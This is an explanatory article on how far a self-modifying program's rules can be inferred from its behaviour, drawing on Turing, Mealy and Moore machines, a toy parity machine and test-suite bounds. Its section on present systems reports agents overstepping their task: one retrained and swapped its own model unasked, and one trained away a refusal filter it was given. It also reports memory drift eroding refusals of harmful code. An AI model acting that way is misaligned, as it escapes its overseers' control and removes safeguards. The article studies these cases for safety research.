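# Inferring a program's logic from its behaviour when it can change itself and keeps no record

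## What it means to infer a programme from its behaviour

Inferring a programme from its behaviour means working out the rules a system follows from its inputs and outputs alone. An observer sends the system an input, notes the output, forms a hypothesis about the rule connecting the two, and tests it on further inputs. Codebreakers have done this with cipher machines, and security engineers do it with communication protocols whose source code they cannot read. In cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in machines and living things, Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) discusses systems that can be observed directly only in part under the heading "Black Box theory".

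The procedure assumes that the same rule produced the first output and the hundredth. But some systems can rewrite their own rules while they run. If nothing logs these changes, the observer has to find out both what the rules are and whether the same rules produced the earlier evidence.

### Programme, state and record

A system's *programme* is everything stored in it that determines how it turns inputs into outputs. In the first computers this was mostly a table of instructions. An AI agent is a language model that other software allows to act over many steps, and its programme includes the code, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the standing instructions and any saved memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) discusses agents that edit their own standing instructions, retrain their own weights or add to a library of stored skills. In one example, a customer-service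 agent writes itself a skill for sending bulk email, which its designers never intended. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes "hyperagents", in which a single editable programme contains both the part that does the task and the part that makes the modifications, so the modifying part can change too.

Saved memory belongs on the list because undoing an edit to an agent's instructions may not restore its old behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) measures this by editing an agent's instructions, letting memory build up, and measuring how far its answers have drifted from the original ones. The experimenters then undo the edit and measure the drift again. They divide the second drift by the first, which gives zero if the original answers have returned and one if undoing the edit did not reduce the drift.

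The *rule in force* is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the programme implements at a given moment, and *self-modification* is a lasting change that the system's own operation makes to the programme. *State* is broader and covers the system's whole condition at a moment, including temporary things such as a half-finished sum. In the report *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), Alan Turing made a similar distinction between a machine's "character" and its "situation". A change of character feels like a change in the machine, while the situation is only the point the machine has reached.

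An observer with *black-box access* can only send inputs and see outputs. *Hidden state* is stored information that the observer cannot see and that affects later outputs. A *record* is any trace the observer can read that shows that a modification happened, when it happened or what it changed. Two programmes are *behaviourally equivalent* if they give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, so an observer with only black-box access cannot tell them apart.

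### A machine as two tables

The standard mathematical model of such a system is the Mealy machine, which George Mealy described in 1955. It has a finite set of states S, a starting state s₀, a set of possible inputs X and a set of possible outputs Y. Two tables do the work. The transition table T gives the next state for each pair of state and input, and the output table G gives the output for each such pair. If the machine is in state sₜ and receives input xₜ, then

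yₜ = G(sₜ, xₜ) and sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, xₜ).

The observer sees the x's and the y's. The s's stay hidden, and so do the tables.

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone holds it with a lever. A lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. An observer who sees the lamp dark cannot tell which of the two dark positions the wheel is in, but can find out by releasing the lever, because the lamp lights after one click from one position and after two from the other. Experiments can therefore reveal hidden state, though not always, and the American mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956 how much they can reveal. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* describes a simple experiment of Moore's kind, in which the experimenter feeds a string of symbols to a copy of the machine and observes the string that comes out.

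Engineers still use the model. *From Automata Learning to Model Checking* (2025) uses the LearnLib software library to infer Mealy machines from black-box protocol implementations, then checks the inferred machines for security faults. But writing out the tables is feasible only for small systems. Turing estimated that the Manchester computer, one of the first to store its own programme, had about 2 to the power 165,000 states.

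### Turing's two remarks

The idea that a machine might rewrite its instructions is about as old as the stored-programme computer. In the *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* (1947), Turing imagined a machine whose initial instruction tables could occasionally modify themselves. He suggested that after some time the instructions might have "altered out of all recognition" while the machine still did worthwhile calculations. In a 1950 paper, he wrote that a machine can observe the results of its own behaviour and "can modify its own programmes so as to achieve some purpose more effectively", which he considered possible in the near future.

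In the same paper, Turing described a small programme he had set up on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, the machine returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for an untried number. He was answering the argument that people cannot be machines because no complete laws govern their behaviour. He held that failing to find such laws is poor evidence that there are none, since a search can fail even when the laws certainly exist. He had made the same point against the philosopher Michael Polanyi at a Manchester seminar in October 1949, where, according to the notes published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, he said it would be impossible to find the programme in "quite a simple machine".

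Nobody knows what the programme did. Copeland and Proudfoot (2023), in *Turing's Wager?*, suggest that it simulated a cipher machine, perhaps a ten-wheel version of the German wartime machine that British codebreakers called Tunny. Such a simulation could have fit within the time and storage available. Two seconds allowed about 1,000 instructions, and the patterns on ten wheels would have taken up only 403 of the 40,000 bits of storage. Turing also had relevant experience, since he had worked on Tunny during the war and advised the British signals agency GCHQ after it.

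A plain ten-wheel Tunny would have been a weak basis for the challenge, though, because Turing's imagined investigator could choose the inputs. Tunny added figures from its wheels to the incoming message, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Anyone who sent it nothing but zeros would get the wheels' own figures back. Each of those figures is the sum of one figure from a wheel of length a and one from a wheel of length b, so the stream k obeys

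k(t + a + b) = k(t) + k(t + a) + k(t + b).

With the wheel lengths that Copeland and Proudfoot list, an observer who had guessed the design would need at most 84 replies to predict all the later ones. Turing may well have used something stronger, and Copeland and Proudfoot allow for modifications. The example still shows how much the difficulty depends on what the observer already knows about the kind of machine. An observer with no idea of the design could only tabulate replies, and if the sixteen figures were decimal, a complete table would take over 600 million years at two seconds a reply.

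*The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* (Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues, 2017) attributes to Turing an argument that a full mathematical description of the brain would take well over a thousand years, since the brain is so much more complicated than the Manchester programme. Copeland and Proudfoot reply that Turing never argued this and that the inference fails anyway, because cipher machines are designed to resist analysis, and a more complicated system that nobody designed to be obscure might be easier to analyse. They seem to be right on both counts, so size alone is a poor guide to how hard a programme is to infer.

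Nothing in Turing's account suggests that the Manchester programme changed itself. His challenge concerned a fixed programme, and he did not ask how the investigator would be affected if the machine could also change its own programme, as described in the other passage.

### The parity machine

A toy system, the parity machine, shows what self-modification adds. It accepts whole numbers from 0 to 99 and outputs "yes" or "no". At first it outputs yes for even numbers and no for odd ones. When it first receives 37, it outputs no, then permanently rewrites its rule so that, from the next input on, it outputs yes for odd numbers instead.

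As a Mealy machine it has two states, E for the even rule and O for the odd rule, and it starts in E.

| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | even | yes | E |
| E | odd, except 37 | no | E |
| E | 37 | no | O |
| O | even | no | O |
| O | odd, including 37 | yes | O |

This table never changes, although the rule in force does. This is one form of a puzzle about learning machines that Turing also noticed. The observer cannot see the table, only a transcript such as this one.

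| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 4 | 17 | 62 | 37 | 80 | 15 | 4 |
| Output | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |

After four steps, the rule "yes to even numbers" seems right. Step 5 contradicts it but does not show that anything has changed, because the fixed rule "no to numbers ending in 7 or 0, yes to the rest" fits the first six outputs. Some fixed rule will always fit as long as no input is repeated, since a list of inputs and their answers is itself a rule. By step 7, the input 4 has produced both yes and no, which no fixed mapping from numbers to answers could do. Two observations that pair the same input with different answers form a *conflict*.

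The conflict leaves a good deal open, even for an observer who is sure that the machine went from the even rule to the odd one:

- The number 37 was the *trigger*, the input that causes the change. This is the truth.
- The machine switches after its fourth input, whatever that input is.
- It switches after the second odd number it receives.
- The trigger was 80, and the new rule took effect at once.
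- Somebody with access to the machine changed the rule from outside.
- The change is temporary, and the even rule will come back.

More inputs can test the last of these explanations, but they can't separate the first four, because a machine of any of those four kinds now follows the odd rule permanently and will give identical answers from step 8 onwards. To tell them apart, the observer would need a second copy of the machine or a way to restore this one to its earlier state. An observer who never sent 37 would be worse off in another way, with a long run of correct predictions and no hint that a second rule existed.

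### With a record and without one

A full version history holds a dated copy of every version of the programme. For the parity machine, it would end the investigation, because the first version explicitly contains the instruction about 37. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes building agents with such a history. It argues that self-modification is dangerous in conventional designs because it is "invisible and irreversible". In the proposed design, the agent's rules are part of the log, so any change to them is also logged, and an engineer can replay a run as it stood before the change. The paper argues for this architecture but does not build or measure a self-improving agent.

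Suppose instead that the observer learns only that something changed, say from a version number that goes from 1 to 2 between steps 4 and 5. The observer can then treat the first four answers as evidence about one rule and the last three as evidence about another, and can rule out 80 as the trigger, since the change came before 80 arrived. But the version number doesn't describe either rule, and the trigger could still have been the number 37, the arrival of a fourth input or the arrival of a second odd number.

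With no record, the observer must infer everything from the transcript, including whether anything changed. Randomness makes this much harder. If the parity machine occasionally gave wrong answers, its second answer to 4 might be a random error. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the same problem for companies that supply AI agents, which cannot tell a real shift in behaviour from ordinary variation when nobody can replay an agent's tool choices and memory updates. These companies have far more than black-box access, so an outside observer is unlikely to do better. The paper recommends measures that include saving snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals. The snapshots would show what changed, but would date the change only to within an interval.

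### Three aims

People who want to know what a programme does may have different aims. The most modest is to predict its outputs. Someone who only ever sends the parity machine numbers below 30 can predict every answer with the rule "yes to even numbers", without knowing about 37. Turing's Manchester challenge was also to predict outputs, but for untried inputs, which is harder.

Another aim is to find the rule in force, which for the parity machine means all hundred answers as they stand at one moment. Knowing this rule does not guarantee correct predictions. An observer who predicted from the whole rule at step 3 would be wrong about every answer from step 5 on. The rule is also hard to find, because asking takes time and a question can itself be the trigger. If an observer sends a fresh machine every number from 0 to 99 in order and writes down the answers, the finished table has yes against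 the even numbers up to 36 and the odd numbers from 39, which was never the rule in force.

The most ambitious aim is to find the mechanism, meaning the stored programme itself and the steps by which it works and changes. With enough fresh copies to test, an observer could establish part of it, such as that 37 is the trigger. But the observer could not tell from behaviour alone whether the machine tests for evenness by dividing by two or by looking up the last digit, or whether it changes its rule by flipping one stored bit or by overwriting a hundred-line table. Turing similarly remarked that observation cannot normally show whether a machine contains a random element, since one that takes its choices from the digits of π can look much the same. At the 1949 seminar he also pointed out that a person adding up figures on a blackboard follows a method of addition and, at the same time, the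 quite different rules of a nervous system. Both explain how the sum gets done, and the figures on the board are compatible with many versions of either. To narrow down the mechanism further, an observer has to look inside. Thwaites and colleagues note that an investigator who could measure the electrical charge on parts of the Manchester computer as it ran would have had fewer candidate programmes to consider.

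## How a programme changes itself, and what stays fixed

It seems contradictory to say that a machine can change its own rules, because a complete set of rules covers every input after every possible history. If the parity machine answers differently once it has received 37, its complete rules already allow for that. Turing raised this puzzle in 1950 about machines that learn. He agreed that complete rules are "quite time-invariant", but answered that learning changes less ambitious rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States without explaining it. He may have meant that Congress can pass and repeal laws while the procedure for doing so stays the same.

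A household example from the same paper applies here, though Turing used it to explain how a computer repeats an instruction. A mother wants her son Tommy to call at the cobbler's on his way to school every morning until her shoes are ready. She puts up a notice in the hall with instructions to do this and to destroy the notice after bringing the shoes home. Tommy's morning routine changes once he collects the shoes, but his habit of reading and obeying notices stays the same and explains the routine both before and after.

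A digital computer stores its instructions in the same place as its numbers, and a part that Turing called the control carries them out in order. His sample instruction is the number 6809430217. The final 17 stands for addition, and the full instruction means "add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302, and put the result in position 4302". If another instruction adds 1,000,000 to this one, it becomes 6810430217, and the machine will now fetch the first number from position 6810. The addition has changed the programme, but the control still interprets ten-digit instructions by the same rules.

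### One larger machine that never changes

Turing's answer has an exact form. Suppose a system switches among k variants of its programme, and each variant is a Mealy machine with at most n states. Suppose also that the variant now running, its state and the incoming input together settle whether the system switches, and to what. Write (i, s) for the situation in which variant i is running and is in state s. When input x arrives, the output comes from variant i's own output table:

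y = Gᵢ(s, x).

The next situation is

(i, Tᵢ(s, x)) if variant i stays in place, or

(j, r) if variant j replaces it and starts in state r.

A single machine can have the pairs (i, s) as its states and these outputs and moves in its two tables, which never change. There are k choices of i and at most n choices of s for each, so the machine has at most k·n states. If it starts in the same pair as the self-modifying system and receives the same inputs, the two give the same output and move to the same next pair at every step, so they are behaviourally equivalent.

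The parity machine has two variants, the even rule and the odd rule. Neither needs memory, so k = 2, n = 1 and the larger machine has two states. These are states E and O in the earlier table, and the rewriting that follows 37 becomes the move from E to O.

An engineer could build that two-state machine as an ordinary programme with one bit of memory, which starts at 0 and becomes 1 when 37 arrives. The programme reads the bit to decide which of the two rules to apply, and its code never changes. The engineer could also build the machine so that its code overwrites itself, as in the original description. Both versions give the same answers to every sequence of inputs, so no experiment with inputs and outputs can show whether the machine modifies its own code or uses hidden memory.

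We can also translate in the other direction, by describing a fixed machine with N states as N one-state variants that keep replacing one another. Turing's wheel with the lamp then becomes a device that rewrites its own programme every second. This is an odd way to describe a wheel, but it is consistent with every output.

k·n is an upper limit. If two variants have identical tables, a switch between them can't be observed, and a smaller machine is enough. But if the switch depends on something else, such as a count of past inputs, the state has to include that count. Some rival explanations of the parity transcript therefore need more states than others. A machine that switches after its fourth input needs five states: four for the even rule, with none, one, two or three inputs already received, and one for the odd rule. A machine that switches after the second odd number needs three, and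 one triggered by 80 needs two. Each rival is a fixed machine, so an observer who concludes that "the programme changed itself" still has to find out which larger machine is running, and larger machines take more testing.

They can also be very large. A store of b rewritable bits can be in 2 to the power b conditions. A language model with 27 billion weights of 16 bits each has 432 billion bits in its weights alone. The reduction is a useful argument about what behaviour can show, but nobody will ever write out tables of that size.

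### Four hard cases

The argument assumes that the system's own state and inputs decide every switch, which is false if an outsider edits the programme. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes work from November 2026 in which the large model GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised the small model's score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Someone who had been sending the small model questions would have seen its answers improve for a reason unrelated to the questions.

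The larger machine is fixed again if we treat the edit as part of the input, so that each input consists of the observer's message and whatever the outsider did at that step. But the observer sees only the message, so the same messages can lead to different answers. The larger machine is therefore no longer equivalent to a fixed machine that responds to the observer's messages alone. Some fixed machine of that kind will still fit any single finished transcript. For example, a machine that counts its inputs and switches rules after the fourth gives the same answers as one that an engineer edited after the fourth. The two could differ on another occasion, when the engineer might make the edit earlier or not at all.

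Random edits require a smaller change to the model, which is to put fixed probabilities in its transition table. Suppose that the parity machine tosses a fair coin when it receives 37 in state E, and switches only if the coin lands heads. The same inputs can now lead to different answers, so no machine with the usual tables can match it. The matching machine still has two states, but its transition table gives 37 an even chance of leading from E to O and an even chance of leaving the machine in E. Two programmes are then behaviourally equivalent if they give every sequence of outputs the same probability, whatever the inputs. The limit of k·n states still holds as long as the current pair and the input fix the odds. There is a limit even for a machine that keeps choosing new rules at random, provided that the present rule and the input fix the odds of each rewrite. The larger machine then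 needs at most 2 to the power 100 states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, because that is the number of ways to answer yes or no to the numbers from 0 to 99.

The limit does not hold for code that can grow without bound. Consider a machine that accepts 1s and 2s, and answers yes whenever it has received equal numbers of each. To keep track, its programme adds a line to its own code for each surplus 1 or 2 and deletes a line when the surplus shrinks. The surplus can be any size, so k is infinite and no finite machine is equivalent. Turing's answer still holds, because "say yes when the 1s and 2s are equal in number" is a complete rule that never changes. He allowed for computers with an unlimited store, and remarked that only a finite part of it can be in use at any one time. For the same reason, a finite machine can match the growing programme in any experiment whose length the observer fixes in advance.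 In a run of at most L inputs, the surplus lies between L extra 1s and L extra 2s, so 2L + 1 states are enough.

The remaining case is a change that survives a *reset*, an operation that returns a system to a known earlier condition so that the observer can repeat an experiment. Suppose the parity machine has a restart button that clears its temporary working but leaves the stored rule alone. The observer sends 4 and gets yes, sends 37, presses the button, sends 4 again and gets no. A fixed deterministic machine can behave like this only if the button does not return it to its start, because the same start and the same input must give the same output. In the larger machine, the button is one more input, and pressing it in state O leaves the machine in state O, so two states are again enough. The observer has learned that something survived the restart, but a rewritten line of code and an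 uncleared bit of memory would both explain it.

### Why the distinction is still useful

People who maintain a system need to know where a change is stored, because this determines how to undo it. A chatbot could give identical answers today whether its fault lies in the current conversation, its saved memory or its weights. Starting a new conversation will remove a fault picked up from the current one. A fault in saved memory will persist until somebody deletes the entry, and a fault in the weights will persist until somebody restores the old weights or retrains the model.

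Knowing how a system tends to change also narrows the search for its rules. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ ways to fill in the tables of a two-state machine that answers yes or no to the numbers from 0 to 99 and has a fixed starting state. Suppose the observer knows that exactly one number triggers a change, and that the change is permanent. The rule for answering in each state can still be anything, but only 100 sets of transitions remain possible, which leaves about 2²⁰⁷ candidates. That is a tiny fraction of the original number, but still far too many to test one by one. The knowledge has to come from outside the transcript, for example from documentation or experience with similar systems.

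### What present systems change

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes state from programme by how long each lasts. Temporary plans and short-term working memory belong to an execution state, which the agent typically discards at the end of a task. Its lasting configuration, A, consists of the model's weights, θ, and the *scaffold*, Σ. The scaffold is made up of prompts, memory, tools and the control code that determines what runs when.

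The survey defines self-improvement as a "self-induced" update operator, U, which acts on this configuration. In slightly simplified notation,

Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁, …, Aₜ; eₜ),

where eₜ is a signal that the agent's own run has produced, such as a test result, a criticism of its work or a proposed edit. "Self-induced" refers to the source of the signal. The operator itself may be an ordinary training procedure that people wrote. When U changes the weights, the agent typically contributes indirectly by generating the data for training. When U changes the scaffold, the agent can make the edit itself. The survey describes scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse.

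U acts as the switching rule in the larger machine, but it introduces most of the hard cases. It can depend on every earlier configuration, so the state must include a growing history. The agent's tasks come from outside, where an observer may not see them, and language models' output is usually partly random. U can also change. The survey describes skills that edit the agent's own configuration and are themselves part of it, so the agent can later improve the skills it uses to improve itself. The reduction still holds when U changes, because it already allowed the switching rule to differ between variants.

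#### Code and tools

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes an agent that edits its own code while the weights of its language models stay the same. In each round, a fixed loop tests the newest version and picks the best version so far, using a score that gives half its weight to accuracy and a quarter each to cost and speed. The chosen version looks through the archive of earlier ones, selects an improvement and writes it. The starting version could change a file only by overwriting all of it, but the agent soon wrote tools for editing selected parts. It later added a tool that finds where a programme defines a given name.

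Robeyns and colleagues measured the effect on 50 questions from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks that people have checked are solvable. Accuracy rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over fifteen rounds, which cost about $7,000. It varied along the way, with 47% at round 9 and 27% at round 13. Differences of a few points mean little with 50 questions, but the gap between the start and the peak is too large to be noise. Versions 11 and 12 both scored 44%, so an observer who followed only this score would have missed a change of programme. The gains were much smaller on mathematics and science questions, where the agent often just passed the problem to a reasoning model that was already good at them, so better code added little to what the fixed weights could already do.

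Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a programme that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), named after that design, replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of the working agents it generates. At each step it selects a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The parent analyses the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system adds the new agent to the archive only if it compiles and can still edit code.

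After 80 such steps, the best agent had raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 20% to 50%, and on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with the original agent making all the modifications, and separately with no archive, so that each new agent had to build on the latest working one. Both versions did worse than the full system. Twice on SWE-bench, an agent that scored below its parent had a descendant that beat every earlier agent.

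The system cannot change its language model, the way it maintains the archive or the way it selects parents. Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the improvement lay in the code by connecting the agents to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that had played no part in the run. With this model, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The improvement persisted after the change of model, which is strong evidence that the system had stored it in the code. An observer with only black-box access could not have run this test, because it requires replacing the model inside the system.

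Later work has made the fixed part smaller. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes a version of the system built from the hyperagents mentioned earlier. In this version, the part that makes modifications can change too, while the evolutionary process and its archive stay in place. Its test score rose from 0 to 0.71 on a non-programming task, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper. The original system had scored close to zero on non-programming tasks unless people adjusted it by hand.

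#### Weights

A model can now also edit its weights directly. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a Python workspace that blocked ordinary training. It could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit. One of the operations available to it replaces a matrix of weights W with

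W − αuuᵀW,

which weakens by the fraction α whatever the matrix contributes in the direction u. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 mathematics problems that the model had not seen. Part of the gain came from answers that no longer ran on until they hit the length limit. On one problem the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times.

A smaller model in the same family, with 9 billion weights, submitted an edit to itself that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The experiment's software did not let any model edit the layers that take in and give out text. The weights of the copy doing the editing also stayed the same throughout the session, and its edits affected only the test runs until the session ended. A user of the finished model would not see that session, so they could not tell the change from an edit by an outsider.

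The same event can be self-modification from one viewpoint and an outside edit from another. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) reports a test in which a coding agent was given routine maintenance of an application. The agent trained and installed a new version of the model behind the application, although nobody had told it to train or replace anything. Future instances of the agent ran on the same model, so the agent had modified itself, but users of the application encountered a change that none of them had made.

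The trigger can be an ordinary complaint. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the application turned plain-language requests into queries in kelp, a language that Irregular had invented. The agent was told that users were reporting wrong answers to kelp queries, asked to make sure the application handled them, and given full access to the command line. It changed the model and left the application's code alone. Irregular had planted six made-up values in the data that the agent used for training. The new model could reproduce three of them (an access key, an email address and a home address), although they had nothing to do with the complaint.

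In another test, Irregular first trained the model to refuse questions about a list of fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The agent wrote a short programme that looped through the names to produce training examples, and training on these removed the refusals. Because the programme produced the examples, the agent did not need answers from the model, which would have refused to give them. These were controlled experiments in which the agent had access to weights, training tools and a way to install the result, so they show that such a change can happen, but not how often it does.

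#### Memory

An agent's behaviour can change a great deal while its code and weights stay the same. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways *misevolution*. In one of their examples, a customer-service agent whose memory contains many cases of refunds leading to good feedback starts offering refunds that customers have not requested. In a medical example from *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of risk, a user remarks that caffeine relieves headaches, and the agent saves the remark as a lesson that can affect its later advice.

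Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked through software-repair tasks for three rounds and summarised its experience as a set of strategies. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with the strategies in its context. It refused 54.4% of the requests, down from 99.4% before it had any memory. The rate at which harmful requests succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, the agent neither refused nor did what was asked in about a quarter of cases. Because the comparison is between an empty memory and a full one, it cannot show whether the content of the strategies caused the fall in refusals or whether any long text about coding would have had a similar effect.

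Training, like memory, can lead to such a decline. Shao and colleagues also had models train on tasks they had generated themselves, and tested the models' safety every 10 steps over 200 steps. Safety fell gradually during training, with no single input that an observer could identify as the trigger.

The coding agent fits both descriptions. Its saved strategies are part of its programme, so it modified itself by adding to them. An engineer who reserves "programme" for code and weights would say that the programme never changed and the agent simply remembered something. Users would see the same refusals and the same failures to refuse under either description. The location of the change matters to the engineer because deleting the strategies would give the unchanged model the same context as before, and its refusals should then return.

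## What a finite set of observations can identify

A self-modifying system usually behaves like some larger fixed machine, so the observer has to work out which one. Edward Moore studied this problem in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) by imagining an experimenter with black-box access to a machine with finitely many states.

### Testing can erase the answer

One of Moore's examples is a machine with four states and two possible inputs, 0 and 1. In his version of the model, the machine always displays its output, which depends only on its current state.

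| State | Display | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the experimenter knows this table and wants to find out which state the machine started in. If the display reads 1, it started in state 4. If the display reads 0, it started in state 1, 2 or 3, and the experimenter has to send an input to learn more.

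There is a test for each pair of states. Input 0 separates state 1 from state 2, because the display changes to 1 from state 1 and stays at 0 from state 2. Input 1 similarly separates state 1 from state 3, and either input separates state 2 from state 3. But no experiment on one machine can separate all three. If the first input is 0, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4, and from then on the machine behaves identically whichever of them it started in. If the first input is 1, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3. Either first input therefore removes the evidence needed to separate one of the pairs. Moore compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a more exact measurement of a particle's position leaves its momentum less certain.

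The experimenter can still find out which state the machine is in now. If the display first read 0, a single input of 1 is enough: the machine is then in state 4 if the display reads 1 and in state 3 if it reads 0. Moore proved that this is always possible when the experimenter knows the table and can tell every pair of states apart. For a machine with n states, n(n − 1)/2 inputs are enough. The Russian mathematician Anatoly Karatsuba soon lowered this limit to (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 + 1 and proved that some machines need that many. For four states, the limit fell from six inputs to four.

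The same thing happened to the observer of the parity machine, if we treat the rival explanations of the change as different starting states of one larger machine. By step 7, all of these states had led permanently to the odd rule. Different questions before the change could have distinguished them.

### One copy or several

Moore called an experiment on one copy of a machine *simple* and an experiment on several copies, all starting in the same state, *multiple*. Two copies are enough to solve the four-state example. The experimenter sends 0 to one copy and 1 to the other. The displays then read 1 and 0 if both copies started in state 1, 0 and 0 if they started in state 2, and 1 and 1 if they started in state 3. A reliable reset works as well as extra copies, because the experimenter can run one test, return the machine to its starting state and run the other.

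A single copy is sometimes enough. Moore considered *strongly connected* machines, in which some sequence of inputs leads from any state to any other. If the number of states is known and no two are equivalent, the experimenter can identify such a machine with one long simple experiment, because they can keep returning to its states and trying new inputs.

The parity machine is not strongly connected, because no sequence of inputs returns it from the odd rule to the even one. A single copy therefore gives the observer only one trial, in which 37 was also the fourth input and the second odd number. To find out which of these caused the change, the observer would have to vary one and keep the others the same, on a copy that has not yet changed.

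The search can be quick with fresh copies. Suppose the observer knows that exactly one number triggers a permanent change. The observer sends half of the numbers to one copy, beginning with 4, and then sends 4 again. If the second answer to 4 differs from the first, the trigger is in that half. Otherwise it is in the other half. The observer then takes a new copy and repeats the test with half of the remaining candidates. Seven copies are enough for a hundred numbers, since 2⁷ is 128. With the same knowledge, the observer could use just one copy, sending 4 after every new number until the answer changes. But this method would give a false result if the machine were counting its inputs, and the observer could not detect the mistake from a single copy.

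### More states than the experiment reached

Moore also proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given exactly the same results, although some further experiment would distinguish them from the original. This holds even if the experimenter has many copies of the machine.

To prove it, we can build such a machine. Let S be the original, with output table G and transition table T, and let L be the length of the longest run in the experiment. The new machine has states (s, i), where s is a state of S and i counts the inputs received so far, up to L. When input x arrives and i is less than L, the machine gives the output G(s, x) and moves to

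(T(s, x), i + 1).

Once i reaches L, the machine gives some output other than G(s, x). It agrees with S on the first L inputs of every run, so the whole experiment would have given the same results, but it disagrees on the next input. The experimenter never sent an input to any of the added states that give the different outputs.

For the parity machine's seven-step transcript, this construction gives a machine with at most 2 × 8 = 16 states that matches all seven answers and then gives the wrong answer at step 8. An eighth question would reveal the error, but the observer could then build a slightly larger machine that first gives a wrong answer at step 9.

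An observer can still show that a machine has *at least* a certain number of states. If a deterministic machine gives different answers to the same question after two different histories, those histories must have left it in different states. The parity machine answered yes to 4 at step 1 and no at step 7, so it has at least two states. More generally, if an observer finds r histories, and for every pair of them some further input sequence produces different outputs after one than after the other, the machine has at least r states. The observer cannot establish a maximum, because the construction above always supplies a larger machine that fits. The minimum holds only if the machine is deterministic, since a one-state machine that answers at random could produce the same conflict.

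Observers often choose the smallest machine that fits the evidence. This is sensible, but Fields (2012), in *Bell’s Theorem from Moore’s Theorem*, points out that, given Moore's result, the evidence does not establish that the choice is correct. Fields, writing about physics, also restates the result in a way that suits self-modifying systems: no finite series of observations can demonstrate that the same system produced all of them. It may be reasonable to hypothesize that one system did, and science could hardly do without such hypotheses. But according to Fields, experimenters have often reported surprising phenomena that came from unnoticed changes in their own apparatus.

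### What a limit on the number of states makes possible

Each machine in Moore's construction is larger than the last, so the construction has to stop if the observer knows that the real machine has at most m states. A finite set of tests can then settle whether a hypothesis is right. Engineers call such a set a *complete test suite*.

The simplest complete suite consists of every input sequence of length n + m − 1, where n is the number of states in the hypothesis and m is the most the real machine can have. Any difference between the hypothesis and the machine will show up within that many inputs. With five possible inputs, n = 10 and m = 12, the suite has 5²¹ sequences, or about 480 trillion.

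The *W-method*, which Vasilevskii and Chow devised independently in the 1970s, needs far fewer tests. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) describes each test as having three parts. The first is a sequence that leads to one of the hypothesised states. The second is any sequence of up to m − n + 1 inputs. The third is a sequence from a set called W, which contains, for every pair of hypothesised states, at least one sequence that produces different outputs from the two states.

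Suppose the machine passes every test. The parts of the tests that lead to hypothesised states, followed by sequences from W, show that the real machine has at least n different states and that the observer knows how to reach them. At most m − n others remain. As long as any are unreached, at least one of them is a single step from a state already reached, so m − n arbitrary inputs are enough to reach them all. One more input tries every transition out of every state, and the sequences from W check where each transition led. The real machine must then be behaviourally equivalent to the hypothesis.

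If the set of inputs is Σ and |Σ| is its size, the number of tests is at most

n² · |Σ|^(m − n + 1),

an upper bound that *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) describes as well known. In the example with five inputs, n = 10 and m = 12, this is 100 × 5³ = 12,500 tests. The tests also get longer as m grows. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the total number of inputs sent grows like the number of tests multiplied by m.

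The parity machine shows how quickly the bound grows with the exponent m. If the observer's hypothesis is the even rule alone, so n = 1, and there are 100 possible inputs, the bound is 100 to the power m.

| Greatest number of real states | A rival explanation that needs this many | Tests | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 triggers the change | 10,000 | under 3 hours |
| 3 | the second odd number triggers it | 1 million | 12 days |
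| 5 | the fourth input triggers it | 10 billion | 317 years |

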